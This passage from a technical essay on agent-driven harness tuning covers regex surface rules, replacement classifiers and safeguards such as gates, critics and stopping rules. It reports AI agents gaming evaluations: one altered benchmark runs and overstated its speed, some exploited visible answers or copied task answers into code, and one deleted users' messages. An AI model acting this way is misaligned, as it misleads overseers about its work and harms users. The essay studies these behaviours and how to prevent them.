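Allowing several labels suits LawBench, because one case can involve several charges. But the rule also selects this prompt for Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages with 77 short labels, where each message has only one correct label. For "I need a new card and I live in the United States", the model returned `order_physical_card; country_support`, but the correct answer was `country_support` alone. In four attempts at each message, the tuned harness got 79.3% of Banking77 messages right at least once, compared with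 89.7% for the untuned one.

Fixing this rule doesn't require a language model. The rule infers from the number of labels whether several labels are allowed. Whoever sets up the task already knows this, so the program can take it from a setting such as `allow_several_labels = False`.

### Trying a stronger embedding model first

MemPalace's developers planned to test plain search with bge-large, a larger embedding model, but had not done so when they wrote their log. They wanted to learn how much of the rise from 96.6% to 99.4% came from their rules and how much a better embedding model could have provided. They reasoned that if plain search with bge-large scored close to 99.4%, the rules contributed less than they appeared to.

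This is the right idea, but 99.4% is the wrong comparison because that version also used a reranker. Without one, the rules took recall at 5 to about 98.4%. A complete experiment needs four results:

| Embedding model | Rules off | Rules on |
|---|---|---|
| Current small model | 96.6% | About 98.4% |
| bge-large | Not yet run | Not yet run |

If bge-large alone reaches 98.4% and adding the rules doesn't improve the score, the developers can delete the rules. If the rules still add a point or more, they may supply something that embeddings lack. The date boost is a likely example, because an embedding of "four weeks ago" doesn't contain the date the user asked. The developers should also run all four versions on reworded and new questions.

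The existing evidence doesn't settle whether a system can lose its rules and keep its ability. On LoCoMo, with the rules on, bge-large raised recall at 10 from 88.9% to 92.4%. But Vectorize's *Embeddings Leaderboard* scores bge-large at 79.1 overall and MemPalace's current model at 81.0. The makers of Grove, another memory system, cite LongMemEval scores for a rival called gbrain of 97.4% with embeddings alone and 97.6% with keywords added, a difference that would be one question out of 500.

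Switching to bge-large would also require the developers to recompute the embeddings of every stored conversation and store 1,024 numbers for each text instead of 384. They should keep the distance measure the same in all four runs. According to *Hybrid Retrieval*, early versions of MemPalace used straight-line distance by default, although the developers had intended cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two embeddings. The two measures can rank conversations differently if the embeddings differ in length.

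### Using old rules to train a classifier

A developer can also use a rule to label training examples and then leave the rule out of the finished system. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built *Snorkel* around this idea. Its users write labelling functions, short programs that either label a text or abstain. One example checks for the word "causes" between a chemical and a disease. It labels the pair as a causal link if the chemical comes first and as no link if the disease comes first, and it abstains if the word is absent.

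Snorkel runs many such functions on unlabelled texts. It estimates how reliable each function is from where they agree and disagree, then combines their votes into a probability for each label. It then trains a classifier on the texts and these probabilities. The classifier takes the whole text as input, so it can learn other phrases that often appear with "causes" and recognise a link when that word is missing.

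In four tasks of this kind, the classifiers' recall (the share of true links they found) was on average 43% higher than the combined functions' recall. Their precision (the share of reported links that were true) sometimes fell. On links between chemicals and diseases, it fell from 52.3% to 38.8%, although F1 still rose. On marriages in news articles, F1 fell from 57.4% to 54.2%.

Language models can now write the labelling functions, as a code-writing model does in *ScriptoriumWS* (2025). The prompt in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) limits each function to ten keywords or regexes and includes an instruction to keep them general. Such instructions don't always produce general rules. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by a customer who found a business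 closed to the public despite its advertised hours. The model-written functions inspected in the paper missed the complaint because they looked for phrases like "rude staff" and "terrible".

Lam and colleagues' results also suggest that developers should label some real examples by hand before they write functions. On seven of eleven datasets, a classifier trained only on a small hand-labelled set beat one trained with Alchemist, an earlier method that uses functions written by a model. On Massive, a set of requests to a voice assistant, the classifier trained on 337 hand-labelled examples had an F1 of 0.533, compared with 0.483 for Alchemist. Lam and colleagues' method reached 0.575 by combining keyword functions with small classifiers trained on word counts and embeddings.

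Lam and colleagues tested letting labelling functions abstain when unsure, and it helped on all three datasets. On YouTube comments, it raised the final classifier's F1 from 0.782 to 0.870. An old surface rule that must always give an answer is therefore a poor labelling function until someone rewrites it to abstain.

Rules from a tuned system are particularly risky as a source of training labels. If one rule supplies most of the labels for an intent, the classifier can learn little more than that rule's trigger. The developer should leave out question-specific rules, take the training texts from real use instead of the benchmark, and test the classifier on inputs that lack the trigger.

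### Replacing one rule from start to finish

Take an invented broadband company whose program sorts customers' messages by intent. During tuning, an agent added a regex that decides whether a customer wants to leave:

```python
def wants_to_leave(message):
    return bool(re.search(r"\b(cancel|terminate|leaving)\b", message.lower()))
```

The rule misses "I've found a cheaper provider, how do I end this?" It also fires on "Please cancel Friday's engineer visit".

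The developer first writes down the ability that the regex imitates: "Decide whether the customer wants to end their broadband contract or asks how to do so." Two colleagues each use this sentence to label the same 20 messages, then compare their answers. They disagree about customers who threaten to leave unless the price falls, so the developer adds that such threats count as yes.

The developer next builds a test of the ability. A colleague who hasn't seen the regex rewords 100 benchmark messages. The developer also draws 400 real messages at random, and two people label them. Forty are from customers who want to leave. The developer must not use any of these 500 messages to write the prompt or train the classifier, so they collect another 600 real messages for that.

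The developer then tries two replacements: a small classifier trained on embeddings of the 600 messages, and a language model prompted with the written definition.

| | Regex | Classifier | Model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark, right out of 200 | 198 | 187 | 190 |
| Reworded messages, right out of 100 | 62 | 85 | 94 |
| Real messages, right out of 400 | 368 | 384 | 392 |
| Leaving customers missed, out of 40 | 14 | 7 | 3 |
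| False alarms among the other 360 | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Cost per 1,000 messages | Almost $0 | Almost $0 | $1 |
| Delay | Under 1 ms | 10 ms | 0.8 s |

The regex's 92% accuracy on real messages is only two points better than that of a program that always answers "no", so the missed customers and false alarms are more informative. With 20,000 messages a month, the regex would make about 1,600 errors, the classifier 800 and the model 400. The model costs $20 a month, or five cents for each of the 400 errors it avoids compared with the classifier. That is probably worth paying for email, but the classifier may be better for live calls, where a 0.8-second pause is noticeable. The company could also use the classifier when its confidence is high and the model for the rest.

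On the old benchmark, the model call gets eight fewer messages right than the regex. A drop is expected, because the agent fitted the regex to those messages. A tuning loop that accepted only higher benchmark scores would reject the replacement. But the lower score doesn't show that the replacement works, because a broken one would also score lower.

The developer reads the messages whose results changed. With the model in place of the regex, two are newly scored as correct and ten as wrong. Six of the ten are requests to cancel an engineer's visit that the benchmark's writer had labelled as a wish to leave, so the regex had been scored as correct for making the wrong decision. The other four are real mistakes by the model, and the developer adds them to the list of known failures.

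For the next two weeks, the program runs the model alongside the regex, which still makes the decisions. A person reads a sample of the messages on which the two disagree, looking for kinds of message that the test lacked. The developer also decides what happens if a call to the model fails. MemPalace's reranker, for example, returns the original order if its model doesn't respond. Here, the program can send the message to a general inbox.

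The developer then switches to the model and deletes the regex, its word list and any automated test that requires the word "cancel" to produce a yes. If the regex stays in the code as an unused option, a later edit could easily switch it back on.

The developer should repeat this separately for each rule, or for each group of rules that act on the same inputs. Suppose they deleted 20 rules at once and accuracy on real messages fell by six points. The loss might come from one rule that needed a replacement, from several rules, or from a sound part of the program that relied on a deleted rule. To find out, they would have to restore the rules in groups, and customers would face the errors in the meantime.

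## Setting up the next tuning run

If the team tunes the cleaned system with the old loop, new surface rules will soon replace the ones it removed. The team can reduce this risk by changing the agent's permissions, the failures it sees, its instructions, and the rules for accepting edits and stopping.

### What the agent may edit

The agent should not be able to edit the scoring code or the tests, and it should have no access to the validation and held-out questions. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) put the code that calls the model and runs commands in a fixed interface and let the agent change everything else.

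Xu also limited how many lines the agent could add in each round, from 500 in the first to 100 in the fifth. In earlier runs without a limit, harnesses had accumulated patterns that held for only one task, and one harness had grown from 49 lines to 1,210. With the limit, three harnesses written by GPT-5.6 Sol ended at 430, 562 and 621 lines. But the limit may not be what kept them short, since in the first of these runs the model added only 262 of the 500 lines allowed in round one and 20 of the 100 allowed in round five. Xu had also lowered the model's reasoning effort, which may explain more of the difference.

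A line limit also does little to prevent keyword rules, because they are short. In round four of the same run, the agent added code that detected the end of a conversation by matching words.

*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a guide to improving systems software with language models, recommends a penalty for each line of code. Suppose the penalty is 0.02 percentage points per line on a benchmark of 500 questions. A three-line keyword rule that fixes one question gains 0.2 points and loses 0.06 to the penalty, so the tuning loop keeps it. A 100-line date parser that fixes eight questions gains 1.6 points but loses 2, so the loop rejects it. A penalty of 0.1 points per line would stop the keyword rule, but the parser would then have to fix more than 50 questions to be kept.

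A limit on new words, patterns and numbers is better targeted. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a separate judge rejects edits that copy failed questions and their answers into the harness, and a cap limits the number of new examples in each file. But a complete ban on literal text would exclude some useful edits. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit that gives the agent a hint after the error "workdir must be an existing directory". It raised the number of successful attempts from 122 to 128 out of 244. The team can allow literals that come from a documented format or a program's messages, and require a reason for any others.

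### What the agent sees of the failures

An agent that reads only a few failures at a time can easily write a rule for each. Xu tested this on GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone apps. Each run used 60 training tasks twice, producing 120 records, but the batch size varied between runs.

| Records per round | Rounds | Training score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 31.7% | 44% |
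| 12 | 10 | 55.0% | 47% |
| 24 | 5 | 48.3% | 54% |
| 60 | 2 | 40.0% | 48% |
| 120 | 1 | 40.0% | 43% |

With 12 records per round, the agent wrote the text and answers of training tasks into its code. With 24, it learned more general things, such as how to format replies. With 120, the records were too long for the model to read. The best size is uncertain because Xu ran each batch size only once, and repeated runs of another setup differed by up to 13 points on GAIA2, so the copied answers are stronger evidence about batch size than the scores are.

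The agent needs much less information about validation questions. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026) gives its agent only overall validation results, and a plain "accepted" or "rejected" reveals even less.

### Instructions against overfitting

A general instruction not to overfit does little by itself. In *The benchmarkpocalypse* (2026), Dan Luu describes having a GPT-5.6 Sol agent build a regex engine, which is software that searches text for patterns. The agent was told not to overfit and worked for a month with almost no supervision. It reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as the widely used Rust regex library on rebar, a large set of speed tests.

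Luu tried the engine on tests that had not been part of the tuning, those for the text-search tool ripgrep. It was about ten times slower than the Rust library, and some searches took so long that Luu gave up waiting. Luu then told the agent that the engine would also be judged on a held-out benchmark. After more work, the engine was 2.4 times slower than the Rust library on the ripgrep tests, and four times slower on the ones Luu considered meaningful.

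The original claim was also wrong because the agent had changed how the rebar tests ran. After Luu corrected this, the engine was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library even on those tests. Luu later found that for one pattern the engine returned the number of matches without reading the text. Luu warns that the post was written quickly and that its figures may contain other errors. The experiment also had no comparison agent that kept working without being told about the held-out tests, so extra time may explain part of the improvement.

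A specific prohibition worked better in a larger study. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) ran each of 13 coding agents three times on each of 34 machine-learning tasks, for 1,326 runs in total. The agents could see the answers used for a public score, but not a second set of answers. In each run, a simulated user asked for a higher public score for up to 30 rounds.

In 403 runs, or 30%, the agent used the visible answers to raise the public score without a matching improvement in the program. The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462. This happened on every task and with 12 of the 13 agents. The true number may be higher, because when Chen and colleagues compared the model that judged the runs with human reviewers, the model missed more cases than it wrongly flagged.

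Chen and colleagues then varied the user's tone and the instructions with four of the agents on three tasks. Agents exploited the answers within five rounds in 25% of runs with mild requests and 75% of runs with angry demands. In the test of instructions, agents given the default prompt exploited the answers in every run. Asking them to treat the answers as held-out data reduced this to 75%, and explicitly banning the use of the answers for training, tuning or prediction reduced it to 8.3%. Each instruction was tested in 12 runs, so 8.3% is one run, and the 95% Wilson interval is about 1% to 35%.

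The two results are compatible because Luu's agent learned that its work would face another test, whereas Chen and colleagues' weaker instruction only relabeled the visible answers. A tuning prompt can include both a warning about hidden, reworded questions and a precise ban, such as "do not add a word or pattern because it appears in a failed question", and it should report scores neutrally. Some agents will still break the rules, so the loop must also check their edits.

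### HarnessCompass: admitting only task-neutral edits

*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop overfitting before an edit is scored. Besides the ban on task-specific edits described earlier, its gate requires every principle to state when it applies.

The gate also controls where an edit goes. An edit to the code must add an action, such as running a test or installing a missing package. General advice belongs in the system prompt or memory. Code that inserts advice into a conversation has to estimate when the advice is relevant, often from signals such as the last command, and that would be another surface rule.

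On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues compared the result with the starting harness and with AHE, a rival tuning method.

| Harness | 50 tuning tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| AHE, 20 rounds | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, gate only, 2 rounds | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Gate and agent feedback, 12 rounds | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Full HarnessCompass, 5 rounds | 66.0% | 60.4% |

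The feedback consists of the task-solving agent's reports on how the harness hindered it. Adding these reports raised the tuning score but lowered the held-out score, although the ten extra rounds may also have contributed. The full method tunes code and written guidance separately, then merges the useful edits.

These results support the gate but don't isolate its effect, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the same loop without it. The gate is also weaker than the JAMS gate, which uses a separate judge, because it is only a set of instructions in the optimising agent's own prompt. And the held-out tasks can't rule out keyword or regex rules that work across the whole benchmark.

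### Drawing each batch from five benchmarks

A rule that fits only one benchmark is less useful when each tuning round also includes tasks from four others. In Xu's main experiment, each round used 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, which covered command-line work, phone apps, Treasury documents, banking conversations and software repair. The same model solved the tasks and then edited its own harness. No training task appeared twice, so a stored answer could not help in a later round.

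The table shows average scores on held-out tasks after five rounds. The production harness was Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models.

| Model | Starting harness | Tuned harness | Production harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% |

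Xu also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on five benchmarks that were not used in tuning. The average score rose from 58.5 to 70.9, close to Codex's 71.2. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 34 to 90 because the new harness shortened command outputs that had ended the run. On the other four, the average gain was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Luna's decline shows a weakness in the method, which accepts any harness that runs and stays within the line limit. Luna had written code that deleted old messages, including users' requests, to save space, and kept changing it to delete more. A validation set could have caught this.

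Mixing benchmarks doesn't guarantee general edits either. In a smaller experiment with two benchmarks and 12 tasks per round, the agent replaced its clarifying questions with one fixed sentence. It then solved 3 of 20 held-out tasks that needed clarification, compared with 14 after tuning only on the benchmark those tasks came from. Xu did not compare five benchmarks with one under otherwise equal conditions, so the benefit of mixing remains unproven.

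A team with one question-answering product can apply the idea by drawing each batch from several customers, document types and question writers.

### RRSI: limiting both proposals and selection

In machine learning, regularisation means discouraging unnecessary complexity so that a model fits less of the noise in its training data. RRSI applies this idea to the edits an agent proposes and to the versions the loop keeps.

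An early proposal can combine three or four edits, but the limit falls to one by the end, which makes it easier to tell which edit produced a late gain. The agent also receives a history of tested edits and their results, and is asked to remove parts that have produced no recent gain. If progress stalls, one proposal in the next round is reserved for a kind of component the agent hasn't tried.

Before a proposal is scored, a critic model reads the changed code and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other benchmark-specific content. The new score can be lower than the best so far, but only within a margin for noise, which is measured by running the unchanged harness repeatedly. A larger gain can justify using more tokens. On the coding benchmark, for example, seven extra successes in 178 attempts would allow token use to rise by up to 185%.

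Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with four other methods, giving each method the same starting harness and number of proposals. They tuned on 120 legal tasks, then tested on 40 held-out legal tasks and three other benchmarks of professional work.

| Method | Tuning tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Average on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
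| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

RRSI gained least on the tuning tasks but most on the other benchmarks. On the held-out legal tasks, its results and Meta-Harness's were too close to show which was better. Meta-Harness's final harness contained 730 words of instructions modelled on the legal benchmark's grading scheme. These instructions named no task, so a search for task names would have missed them.

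The first RRSI run averaged 43.6 on the other benchmarks, and a second averaged 43.7. The first run's average fell to 41.9 without the limits on proposals, 41.0 without the selection rules, and 40.3 without either. These tests don't measure the critic's effect separately. In the coding run, the critic rejected only one of 38 proposals, because the agent had mislabelled the component it changed. The agent may have avoided benchmark-specific edits, or the critic may have missed some.

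The selection rules probably reject some useful edits too. One coding proposal gained 1.7 points but used 26% more tokens, and the loop rejected it because the gain was within the noise margin. When a score change is within that margin, RRSI also gives credit for saving tokens. In a question-answering system, this favors a regex that answers before the model is called, because it saves all the tokens the call would have used. A team that borrows this rule should give no credit for tokens saved by bypassing the model on decisions that require understanding.

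### When to stop

A loop that accepts any increase in the average score will accept many useless edits. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a figure of about 60% for changes with no real effect. It also describes a check that credits an edit only if the new code ran. A firing log makes this check easy.

The rule in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) accepts an edit only if the gain is large enough and the harm to existing successes is small enough, after allowing for sampling error in both. This is stricter than the rule in *Self-Harness* (2026), which mainly requires that pass rates don't fall.

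Small false gains can also keep a run going too long. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that accepted any edit with a positive validation result on LongMemEval, the benchmark used to tune MemPalace. In one run, the gain was 9 percentage points after the third accepted edit but had fallen to 1 point by the end. The paper proposes accepting only edits that gain at least about 2 points, and stopping when further edits fix no more questions than would be expected from noise.

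*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) decides when to stop with a sequential test, which updates the evidence after each round. Evidence for stopping grows when questions improve by less than a chosen minimum. The method starts a new count each round so that large early gains don't hide a later stall. When it stops, it returns the version from before the estimated start of the stall.

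The last accepted edit needs its own check, because no later round will expose a mistake. When Xu continued tuning GPT-5.6 Sol on a new benchmark, the final edit made the agent end certain tasks as soon as it sent a message. The agent had previously solved 8 of 20 GAIA2 tasks in which the situation changed after the first message, and now it solved none. The final batch included four old GAIA2 tasks, but none of this kind.

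### Refreshing the questions from real use

In *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, Meiklejohn calls a held-out set "a promise about unavailable information". Once that information is revealed, it can't be made unavailable again, so questions can move in only one direction. New questions enter the held-out set, become validation questions after the final test, and later become search questions. A team that labels 40 real questions a month needs five months to collect a new held-out set of 200.

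The team should draw these questions at random from real use, remove personal information and have two people agree on each answer. Langfuse (2026), a company that sells monitoring software for AI applications, advises developers to read random records as well as flagged ones, because flags reveal only problems that somebody thought to look for. Reported failures are useful but belong in the search set, because adding them to a random sample would make the system look worse than it is.

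### A plan for 500 labelled questions

Suppose a team has 500 labelled questions that nobody has used for tuning. It keeps related questions together, as described earlier, and divides them like this:

| Set | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 150 | Five batches of 30, one per round |
| Validation | 150 | The agent learns only whether a proposal passed |
| Held-out | 200 | One final test, with one rewording of each question |

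A colleague who hasn't seen the code writes the 200 rewordings. The prompt includes the ban and the warning about hidden questions. The agent submits one proposal per round, with up to four separate edits in the first round and one in the last. A different model reads the code and a list of its new literals, and a script counts the questions answered without a model call. Proposals that pass these checks go to validation.

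The validation gate uses the coin-toss test at the 1% level. A proposal passes if it fixes at least 7 questions and breaks none, fixes at least 10 and breaks one, or fixes at least 12 and breaks two. Over five rounds, the risk of accepting a worthless proposal is at most about 5%, if the agent learns nothing useful from earlier decisions. The gate will reject a sound edit that fixes only three questions, but the team can retest it when more questions are available.

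The run stops after two rejected proposals in a row, and the team keeps the last accepted version. If the agent has read hidden questions or changed the scoring code, the run stops immediately and the team discards all the agent's edits.

After tuning, the team runs the starting system and the tuned one on the held-out questions and their rewordings. Suppose tuning adds 24 correct answers on the originals but 6 on the rewordings. The gain is then 18 questions, or 9 percentage points, smaller on the rewordings. If results vary as much as in the earlier 200-question example, the 95% interval for this difference is about 2 to 16 points.

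That result should stop the release. The team should look for the cause in the code and test any repair on new questions. With 200 questions, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a lost gain of 10 points, but it will usually miss a lost gain of 3 points.
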